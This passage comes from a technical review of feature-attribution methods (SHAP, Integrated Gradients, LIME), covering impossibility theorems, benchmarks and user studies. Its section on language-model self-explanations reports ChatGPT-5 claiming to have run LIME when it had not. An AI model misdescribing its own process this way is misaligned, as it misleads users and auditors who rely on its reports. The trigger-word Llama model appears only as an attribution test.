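Adversarial training usually serves to protect a classifier from attack. At each step, an algorithm searches for a small change to the image that raises the classifier's error as much as possible, and the classifier trains on the result. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied what this does to gradient-based explanations. They began with a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w·x), for which the gradient ∇f satisfies

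‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

The second derivative H″ measures how sharply the function H bends. A model with less curvature or smaller weights therefore has steadier gradients, and halving the weights cuts the bound to a quarter. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but it suggests why training that makes a network less sensitive to small changes might also stabilise its explanations.

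Adversarial training made the explanations less stable relative to the network's output, so Bhusal and colleagues added a blur inside the network to suppress abrupt changes in its feature maps. After the first block of layers, the modified network blurs each feature map, recombines the blurred maps, and adds the result to the originals. The table shows the results for plain gradients.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Instability relative to output | ROAD |
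|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with blur | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blur | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
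| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial with blur | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

(Sparsity is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the attribution. For ROAD, higher means that accuracy falls faster as the top-ranked pixels go.)

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets, and the maps changed less when noise was added to the image. But the values in the fourth column got worse, which indicates that a map could still change noticeably while the predicted class stayed the same and the network's raw scores hardly moved. Blurring reduced this instability in every case, though only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10, and never to the level of ordinary training. Other filters gave mixed results. Mean and median filters produced more stable maps than ordinary training on ImageNette, but less stable maps than adversarial training alone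 with Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST.

The apparent trade-off may come partly from the measure, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's raw scores. If noise changes a map by 10% and the raw scores by 0.1, the ratio is 1. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 6% and 0.03, the ratio rises to 2 even though the map is steadier. Since adversarial training is meant to keep outputs steady, reporting the two changes separately would be more informative.

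The evidence on faithfulness is weaker than the evidence on sparsity. After adversarial training, the ROAD score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10, with or without the blur, but on Fashion-MNIST it fell from 0.32 to 0.31, and to 0.28 with the blur. These scores come from different networks, and a network that is more sensitive to missing pixels will lose accuracy faster even if the explanation is no better. Testing a random pixel ranking on each network would help separate this sensitivity from the quality of the explanation.

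Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate the maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with the blur. Their ratings of whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision averaged 2.08, 2.99 and 3.33, respectively. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the map from the blurred network the easiest to understand.

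These ratings measure plausibility. Plausible maps can mislead, because the networks the students trusted more were about 10 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. Adversarial training did raise accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 4.8% to 54.3%, but the students could not have learned that from the maps.

### When the retrained model replaces the original

One objection to all these methods is that they explain a different model from the one people wanted explained. Retraining can change which features a model uses, even if its accuracy stays the same. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites research in which the same feature had attributions of opposite sign in models with nearly identical accuracy. A bank that retrained its lending model on masked applications therefore could not use the new model's scores to explain a refusal by the old one.

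Madsen and colleagues reply that people can use the retrained model itself, unlike the networks that ROAR trains. Steerling-8B is already an example, since Guide Labs runs its Clarity platform on the instruction-tuned version (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*). The reply works for a developer choosing what to deploy next, but it doesn't help an outside auditor, who usually has to take the model as it is.

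Whether to retrain a model for better explanations also depends on whether the new model is good enough to replace the old one. Masked fine-tuning easily meets that standard on Madsen and colleagues' datasets. Adversarial training is much harder to justify for its explanations alone, since it reduced accuracy on ImageNette by 25.5 percentage points. If a customer later fine-tunes a model without masks, it may lose its ability to handle missing inputs, as RoBERTa did, so someone would have to check the explanations again after each update.

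## The theorem that complete attributions need not predict local behaviour

Most of the repairs to Shapley values and Integrated Gradients preserve completeness, so the scores still add up to the prediction minus the output at the reference input. But people who read the scores often want to know something else, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's chance of getting a loan.

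Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, if the class of possible models is rich enough, no test based on a complete and linear attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to small changes in a feature. "Linear" here means that when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the marginal average are both complete and linear.

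### Two models with the same attribution

One feature is enough to show the core of the proof. Let the input be 1 and the reference input 0, and compare two models:

Straight model: f(x) = x

Bent model: f(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x

Both models output 0 at the reference input and 1 at the actual input. Since there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages a gradient of 3 over the first half of the bent model's path and −1 over the second half, which gives 1. But if the feature rises from 1 to 1.1, the straight model's output rises to 1.1 and the bent model's falls to 0.9.

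Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. Suppose the bent model started at 5 instead of 0 and fell in a straight line to its old value of 1.5 at x = 0.5. Nothing would change near the input, but the score would be 1 − 5 = −4. Any other score could be produced by changing the starting value.

The general proof uses the same construction for any input and any local behaviour. It keeps the function unchanged near the input and adjusts its slope further away until the score reaches the required value. For several features, it sums one such function per feature, and linearity keeps each function from affecting the other features' scores.

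Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of specificity and sensitivity. Suppose a user has to decide whether raising the feature raises the output (the default answer) or lowers it. Specificity is the probability of keeping the default when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class. A user who sees a score of 1 and answers "lowers" with probability p will be right about the bent model with probability p and about the straight model with probability 1 − p. Therefore

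specificity + sensitivity ≤ (1 − p) + p = 1

Tossing a coin without looking at the attribution score gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1. The theorem shows that no complete and linear method can guarantee a higher total.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem makes assumptions about the reference and the models. The reference must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A black image usually meets this condition, and so does a training set with at least one row outside the neighbourhood. The feature must also be continuous, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for features with more than a few discrete values.

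The theorem requires the class of models to include functions that have the required behaviour near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, can represent any such function. The theorem still holds if the models' steepness is limited, but it does not apply to linear models, because a straight line cannot change direction between the reference and the input.

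A limit on curvature can also help. In the one-feature example, if the second derivative never exceeds C in absolute value, the score differs from the slope at the input by at most C/2, so a score above C/2 guarantees that the output is rising there. The curve 3x − 2x² has a score of 1 and a slope of −1 at the input. Its second derivative is −4, so the score would have to exceed 2 to guarantee a rising output.

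Because the theorem is about the worst case, it doesn't establish how often scores mislead people about the models they train. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the score is wrong across a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, the score had the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the curves. However, the calculation assumes the reference values average zero, which the published statement doesn't require. With n = 2, references of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers give the wrong sign for about 31% of the curves, but a single reference of 0.8 does so for only about 2%, because the curve has less room to turn between 0.8 and 1.

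The theorem also doesn't cover some questions, such as how much output is lost when a feature returns to its reference value. When the feature returns from 1 to 0, the output of both the straight and the bent model falls by exactly 1, as the score predicts. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a feature's score under any complete and linear method equals the output lost when that feature alone returns to its value in a fixed reference input. This rule fails when features interact, which is why the small two-feature model's deletion scores differ from its Shapley values.

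### How far the plain gradient escapes

The plain gradient is not complete, and it gives the right direction for both the straight and the bent model. Bilodeau and colleagues say it always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the neighbourhood is small enough. Their formal statement requires one width to work for the whole class of models, but in the proof they choose the width after choosing the model. For any fixed width, some function is flat at the input but steep elsewhere in the neighbourhood, and its gradient at the input doesn't detect that sensitivity. The claim holds if all the models share a limit on curvature.

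Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reached a similar conclusion using a different definition. They start with all the functions in a class that make the same prediction for an input, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, as measured by how well its functions can fit random noise. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, but become informative if the functions are restricted to those with small gradients and little curvature. SHAP scores are uninformative for the class of all decision trees and informative if the trees are shallow. A developer can also make an explanation informative by certifying that it holds throughout a region around the input.

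Günther and colleagues' conclusion that current local explanations are meaningless without such assurances is too strong for someone with a narrow question. A gradient at one point rules out almost every function, but the functions that remain can be just as complicated everywhere else. The gradient can therefore be uninformative by their definition and still correctly give the effect of a tiny change to the input. Their result is a bigger problem for an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about a whole model from explanations of single inputs.

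### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions fail on networks trained in the usual way. They used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test examples.

They found the right answers by moving one feature at a time up to 10% of its range in either direction. One task was to predict whether raising the feature would give a higher average output than lowering it, which matters to someone trying to reverse a decision. The other was to detect features to which the output was unusually sensitive, which helps check whether the model relies on features it should ignore.

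SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but they failed in many cases. On images, all the methods were close to random. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks for tabular data may have learned simpler functions, whose slope at the input better predicts nearby behaviour.

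These tests may understate how much users can learn from SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores. For the first task, a higher score counted as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. But for the model 2x, with a reference input of 0, the score at x = −1 is −2, even though raising x raises the output. A user who knows the reference can divide −2 by the input's difference from it, −1, and recover the slope of 2. Bilodeau and colleagues shifted the tabular features to have a mean of zero, so with a reference of zero, many feature values would fall below the reference and their scores would have the opposite sign to the slope, even in a linear model. SHAP has the same problem when it averages over the training data.

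This could help explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum, since no value in the data can fall below it. Bilodeau and colleagues note that other researchers have read the scores without this correction, so the experiments test common practice, but they are weaker evidence about how well a more careful reader could do. The image results are harder to explain by the missing correction, because the reference there is black, which is the minimum, and the gradient has no reference.

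### Repeated queries

Someone who knows exactly which input change they care about can make it and run the model again, without computing an attribution. For example, an applicant can find out what the model would output if their income were 5% higher with one more evaluation.

Checking a whole range takes more evaluations. Suppose the slope of the output never exceeds 1, and the user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. If it can, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch at least 0.01 long, which is a fifth of the range, because it cannot change any faster. Testing 11 random values then has a probability of at least 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91%, of finding a difference. If the feature has no effect anywhere in the range, the test never finds one.

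Bilodeau and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind, including for features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, they calculated that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a change of this size more than 90% of the time, again without false alarms. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features. They also proved that, in the worst case, no other test could do much better, so using far fewer evaluations requires some knowledge of the model's structure. Repeated queries are practical for a specific question about a few features, but they don't replace a map of a whole image.

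### Rebuilding attribution without completeness

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that completeness and the requirement that unused features score zero are both too restrictive. They prove that these two properties, together with a stronger form of linearity, force the scores to be close to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the reference when the model is smooth and nearly linear. When the model is strongly curved, the scores can be far from that product. For example, for the curve 3x − 2x² at x = 1, with a reference of 0, the gradient times the distance is −1, while the complete score is 1.

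They propose keeping linearity and building attributions up from very simple models:

1. Take a model that outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and choose a score for each feature.
2. Approximate the real model by a weighted sum of many small boxes.
3. Add up the scores with the same weights.
4. Make the boxes smaller. If similar models have similar scores, the sum approaches an integral of the model's output.

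With their first choice of scores for two features, each feature's score is the model's average output when that feature stays fixed and the other ranges evenly from 0 to 1. For the small model f = x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), this gives 3.5 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. For the model 6·x₁, it gives 6 and 3, even though x₂ doesn't affect the output. The 3 is the model's average output, and subtracting it from both scores would leave 3 and 0.

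Dropping completeness doesn't guarantee that attributions will predict local behaviour. With one feature, the same choice gives a score equal to the model's output at the input, which is 1 for both the straight and the bent model. But the framework also allows negative weights, so an attribution can subtract the output at 0.9 from the output at 1, giving 0.1 for the straight model and −0.1 for the bent one. This is a repeated query written as an attribution, and it distinguishes the models because the user has specified the change.

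Taimeskhanov and Garreau also derive exact formulas for ReLU networks and show how to choose weights that maximise recall, the share of important features that an attribution finds. The recall result covers linear models whose important features are already known. It places no limit on the scores of unimportant features, so high recall alone wouldn't make an attribution faithful. The framework makes the choices behind an attribution explicit, but users must still decide which choice answers their question.

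### Which repairs the theorem covers

| Repair | Does the theorem apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LeverageSHAP, PolySHAP, RegressionMSR, OddSHAP | Yes, with a fixed reference input or the marginal average | Even the exact Shapley values are subject to it |
| Guided IG, Spectral IG, Blur IG, Expected Gradients | Yes | For a sum of one-feature functions, the path makes no difference |
| IDGI | Not formally | It is complete but not linear |
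| SHAP with the conditional average | Only if the features are independent | The two averages are then the same |
| LIME, GLIME, ABLE, SmoothGrad | No | Their scores are not complete |
| SPEX and ProxySPEX | No | They fit a function with interactions to the outputs for masked inputs |

More accurate Shapley estimators therefore cannot solve this problem, and neither can better paths between the same two points. The theorem does not formally cover IDGI, but IDGI has the same problem. It gives no credit to features with a gradient of zero, so the only feature in the straight and bent models gets the full change of 1 in both. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for the conditional average when features are correlated, but they leave the proof to future work.

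A method that the theorem does not cover can still be wrong, as the gradient's results on images show. The theorem also does not cover training on masked text, because a word is either present or missing, with no values in between.

### Collinear features and retrained models

A theorem from May 2026 concerns what happens to attributions when someone retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated) and equally good models rank them in opposite orders. They define the three terms as follows:

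- A faithful ranking puts features in the order of their scores in a given model.
- A stable ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- A complete ranking has no ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

The scores are absolute SHAP values averaged over a dataset, so the theorem is mainly about global rankings.

To prove the theorem, suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, and one training run produces the model 6·x₁ while another produces 6·x₂. The two models make the same predictions on the data, but a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the first model and x₂ first for the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so it either ranks the features wrongly for one of them or leaves them tied, which makes it incomplete. Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

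An explanation of one fixed model can still be correct, as ranking x₁ first is for 6·x₁. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. The conflict appears only when people expect the same ranking to describe other models too.

Such conflicts are common in their experiments. On breast-cancer data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in importance in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. They also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and looked for correlated pairs whose order differed from the majority in more than 10% of the models. At least one such pair appeared in 52 datasets, or 68%. This count includes swaps between unimportant features, so it does not measure what the paper's introduction reports, which is that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets. Correlated features do not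 always swap. Data from Lending Club, a loan company, contained three correlated pairs, and all were stable because the features in each pair differed greatly in importance.

Caraker and colleagues recommend DASH, which averages the scores over many retrained models and reports features as tied when the models don't clearly separate them. This can take a lot of training. Averages over 25 models still disagreed about the breast-cancer pair 30% of the time, and their formula suggests that it would take about 120 models to bring this down to 5%.

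Averaging scores across models suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements generally help to predict a disease, but it is harder to justify for explaining a loan refusal. In a simulation with 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal changed for 43.2% of them depending on which of 25 retrained models supplied it, and averaging gave every applicant a stable reason. But a lender makes each decision with one model. If that model is 6·x₁, averaging its scores with those of 6·x₂ would give x₂ as a joint reason for the refusal, even though x₂ played no part in it.

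## Tests with known answers and results in applied work

Bilodeau and colleagues' worst-case theorem does not establish how often a method is wrong about a particular model. To measure that, researchers need a model whose correct attributions they already know. They can build one by setting its weights by hand.

### Networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks that each do one simple thing, much as a unit test checks a single function. One network adds up its inputs with fixed weights. In another, a switch feature cancels the effect of a second feature, as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less informative. In a third, a categorical feature changes the weight of a numerical one, so salary could count for more in one age group than in another. A fourth treats zero as informative, as a model of heart disease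 should treat a heart rate of zero.

Lee and colleagues generated data for each network and compared the attributions with an answer key. They derived the key by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. The table shows the mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Informative zeros | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
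| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 |

Gradient times input fails on informative zeros because it multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, which is zero. The first three methods do equally badly on cancelling features. When the switch is on, the gradients inside the network drop to zero, so both features get a score of zero. On networks trained from data to do the same task, the errors of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients were about a third as large. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients drop to zero.

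KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same values, but Shapley sampling's error on cancelling features is about a ninth of KernelSHAP's. Most of the difference probably comes from KernelSHAP using too few coalitions, and better estimators could reduce it. KernelSHAP's errors have been attributed to its linear surrogate, which can't follow a nonlinear model. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because the linear fit returns the exact Shapley values of any model if it uses all the coalitions.

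Some of the errors on interacting features may come from the answer key. A key based on removing one feature at a time can credit a single feature with the whole effect of an interaction, while Shapley values divide that effect among the features involved, so even exact Shapley values would count as errors under that key.

The tests also exposed a software error. In one classifier, some features add the same amount to the raw score of every class, so they have no effect on the probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these features zero attribution, but its average error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum, a popular library of attribution methods, applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. When they moved it, the error fell to zero. In other comparisons that ran Captum's version on class probabilities, errors attributed to DeepLIFT may have come from the library.

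For text, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give one fixed reply whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. Removing one token at a time put all of the attribution on the trigger. Shapley sampling put 67% there, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%. This task suits removing one token at a time because the reply depends on one word. In another version of the model that responded to the trigger less reliably, no method put more than 8% on the trigger.

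The image tests use trained networks, which may rely on the background, so they have the same weakness as boxes drawn around objects. On pictures of shapes against varied backgrounds, about 95% of the attribution fell inside the shape for a convolutional network and about 70% for a vision transformer.

### Edited sentences and GPT-2's internal features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, created known answers by editing sentences. They studied 32,768 internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, then used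 SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

One test used 100 minimal pairs of sentences, made either by deleting the only word that expressed an opinion or by adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. The features whose activation changed must represent the edit, so a good attribution should rank them above other features chosen at random. The probability that a changed feature ranked above a random one (the AUROC) was 0.52 for deletions and 0.79 for insertions, where 0.5 is chance.

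Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. Another possible explanation is that they read the activations only at the last token, and the added clause always comes at the end, while a deleted word can be anywhere in the sentence. SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 other sentences also reached 0.79 for insertions, even though they were the same for every pair, so the good result for insertions doesn't require an explanation specific to the sentence.

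Another experiment measured how increasing one feature at a time inside GPT-2 changed its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. With a nonlinear probe, the scores of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated with the sizes of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and their signs did not predict the direction of the effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right about GPT-2.

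These correlations could have been low even if SHAP was faithful to the model it explained. SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions measured changes in GPT-2's own predictions, and a probe can use information that doesn't affect those predictions. Measuring each intervention's effect on the probe as well would show whether SHAP misrepresented the probe or the probe used information that GPT-2 didn't.

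### Comparisons on tabular data

Applied comparisons usually have no known correct attributions to check against, so they rely on removal tests and measures of stability. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets with logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in the model's output.

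The results were divided into ten groups by model accuracy. The table gives the range of the group averages for inputs that all three models classified correctly.

| Method | Correlation of scores with removal effects | Average change under slight noise | Largest change under slight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.63 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 1.34 to 3.08 |
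| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.07 to 0.64 | 0.70 to 5.89 |

LIME had the smallest worst-case changes in every group, but its average change was smaller than feature ablation's in only five of the ten groups. Its scores had little relation to the effects of removing features.

The high correlations for feature ablation are largely automatic, because the measure alters features in much the same way as the method. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar problem with using completeness to measure faithfulness, since complete methods pass by definition. Pereira and colleagues also used a version of the deletion test, on which the three methods' averages never differed by more than about 0.04 within a group. LIME therefore looks far less faithful than the other two methods on the correlation measure, but about as faithful on the deletion test.

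The settings probably hurt the performance of both LIME and KernelSHAP. Each used 200 samples per explanation, but the datasets had about 93 features on average, and one had 1,776, so a linear fit often had little data for each coefficient. KernelSHAP had about two evaluations per feature, compared with about 100 in the OddSHAP benchmark. LIME also combined a narrow kernel width of 0.1 with a ridge penalty, a combination that Tan and colleagues found could shrink all its scores towards zero. The results are a reason for caution when using these methods with few samples, but they don't show how well-tuned versions would perform.

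An audit by Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, illustrates how a faulty measure can mislead. They trained models to predict levels of chronic malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features, using only 253 records. To test an explanation, they replaced its top k features with their averages and calculated

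Fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k features)| / |f(x)|

Ralinirina and colleagues got a result of about 0.62 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, whether they removed 3 features or 82, and whether SHAP or LIME had ranked them. They conclude that the model was so confident that the measure could no longer be used to tell good explanations from bad ones.

A more basic problem with the formula is that a high value is treated as good, even though the value is high when the prediction barely changes, which happens when the removed features don't matter. A value of 0.62 means that the output changed by 38% on average. If removing three features changes the output as much as removing 82, both explanations may have correctly found the few features the model depends on. Removing three random features would help show whether they did.

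The formula also affects which explanation the audit recommends. For a neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the output by 1.6%, while removing SHAP's changed it by 16.1%. Yet the audit's Trust Score, which averages fidelity and stability, is 0.81 for LIME and 0.73 for SHAP. If fidelity were defined as the size of the change instead, SHAP would score higher, at about 0.47 compared with 0.43 for LIME.

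TreeSHAP also gave every feature a score of zero for some XGBoost predictions, which Ralinirina and colleagues interpret as another effect of overconfidence. But SHAP scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output, so if they are all zero, the prediction must equal the average. One possible cause is that the program explained a class that the model almost never predicts, since one of the four classes had only three records.

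Metamorphic testing can be used when the correct answers are unknown. A tester specifies relations that should hold between a program's inputs and outputs, then looks for violations. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) test relations between a model's attributions and its response to small shifts in its features. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 models of Californian house prices and 27 of wine quality. The table shows how often the relations failed.

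| Expected relation | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature affects the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Two models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Both methods usually identified which of two features mattered more, but the sizes of their scores were much less reliable. Between 26% and 33% of the features with scores near zero still noticeably changed the prediction or the explanation.

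Some of these failures don't indicate unfaithful scores. For example, if both features average zero in the data, the model 2·x₁ + x₂ has SHAP scores of 0.2 and 1 at the input (0.1, 1). These scores correctly divide the difference between the model's output and its average output. But the model is twice as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, so the first relation in the table fails. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explainer is at fault. They used only 50 test inputs and one size of shift.

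Spieker and colleagues also compared explanations of equally accurate models. SHAP gave two models different top features in 10% of comparisons on house prices and 12% on wine. In most of those cases, the models did not differ in sensitivity as the explanations implied, and the results were close to chance. With LIME, the top feature differed in only 3% of comparisons on house prices and under 1% on wine. Either a single feature dominates in nearly all the models, or LIME misses differences between them, and the study does not settle which. An auditor choosing between two models would need to know, because if LIME misses differences, the auditor could miss a reason to prefer one.

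### Explanations written by language models

A user can also ask a language model to score the reasons for its own answer, which takes only one query. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested such self-explanations from Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B. The models had to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. The researchers created three of the ten datasets themselves so that the models could not have seen them in training.

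The study measured faithfulness with a deletion test, removing fields or words and plotting the F1 score, a measure of accuracy. A smaller area under the curve indicates a more faithful explanation. Self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, while methods that query the model with altered records scored below 0.1. The order of the fields in a self-explanation also changed with the wording of the prompt. For Claude and Llama, the rank correlation between orderings from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5.

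Teofili and colleagues then asked each model how it had calculated its scores. ChatGPT-5 most often described running LIME and gave the formula for LIME's kernel, although it had not done this calculation. In several other answers it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude consistently described a rule of thumb based on where the two records differed and said that it had not run LIME. Llama's descriptions changed from one record to the next.

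One of the more faithful methods, CERTA, copies values from another record until the model's answer flips. It scores each field by how often the field was among the changes that caused a flip. CERTA's proposed edits changed the model's answer every time, but this is guaranteed because CERTA proposes only edits that have already worked in its search. The whole-field edits that the models proposed worked 63% to 81% of the time. CERTA is useful to someone who wants a working edit, but finding one takes many queries.

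Teofili and colleagues' hybrid method, Ellmer, uses self-explanations to narrow the search:

1. Ask the model to explain its answer with three different prompts: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request with ten worked examples.
2. Keep the features that appear most often among the top-ranked ones. By default, this means half of the fields or five words.
3. Run CERTA or a similar method on those features only. If their total score is below 0.5, add more features.

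When Ellmer used CERTA for the final step, its faithfulness was on average within 0.01 of CERTA's. Across all the tests, the full methods were slightly more faithful, and the difference was statistically significant. Teofili and colleagues summarise the saving as up to tenfold, but in their detailed results they report processing 10 to 100 times fewer tokens.

Ellmer depends on the self-explanations to include the features that matter. If a model relied partly on a feature that its explanations always left out, Ellmer might never test that feature. This is acceptable for finding out why a model matched two product listings, but risky for an auditor who suspects that a model is using a protected characteristic.

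*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's self-explanations help to predict its answer to a changed version of the question, compared with predicting from the original answer alone. It concludes that they do. This is compatible with Teofili and colleagues' findings, because an explanation can help to predict how a model will behave and still rank individual features badly. The explanations were more reliable for some features than others. The risk ratio for highly misleading explanations was 1.83 for radiation therapy in questions about breast cancer recurrence, but about 1 for race, sex and age in questions about income.

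### Whether people benefit

There is little evidence that more faithful attributions help people find a model's errors or make better decisions, and several studies have found no clear benefit. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments that gave people either correct or deliberately wrong explanations for tasks such as identifying birds. The wrong explanations made people perform worse. However, these explanations were obviously wrong, so the results may not hold when one explanation is only slightly less faithful than another.

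Three studies that compared real attribution methods on images found little connection between faithfulness scores and human performance. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between the scores and how accurately people classified images with an AI's help. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a model's outputs and also found no clear link. On some datasets, people did worse with the methods that scored higher. Kares and colleagues found that faithfulness measures, tests of understanding and people's own ratings favoured different methods. In such studies, people can often recognise the image without help, and the attribution maps differ in appearance and complexity, so a real benefit could be hard to detect.

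To avoid these problems, Baer and colleagues invented an AI that classified artificial time series using one region of each series, so participants could not use prior knowledge. Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps that overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They practised on 20 examples with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback.

Participants predicted the AI less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but their accuracy was no lower at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive and, with about 50 people in each group, doesn't establish that 85% overlap is good enough. Less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, and even with perfect heatmaps only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted well still described the wrong pattern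 when asked what the AI had used.

This is good evidence that large errors in an explanation can matter to people, but it gives little support for pursuing very small gains. Some repairs improve on the closest competing method by tiny margins, such as the 0.44% average improvement that Myana and colleagues reported on ImageNet. It's unclear how such a margin would translate into overlap with a true region, or whether anyone would notice it. The heatmaps were also artificial, and predicting an AI's decision is different from noticing that the decision is wrong. A more direct test would be to explain one flawed model with both an original method and its repaired version, and count how many people find the flaw with each.

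Asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor substitute for a test with a known answer. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so people may be least able to judge how well they understand a model when its explanation is partly wrong. The ratings that 65 students gave to maps from adversarially trained networks have the same weakness.
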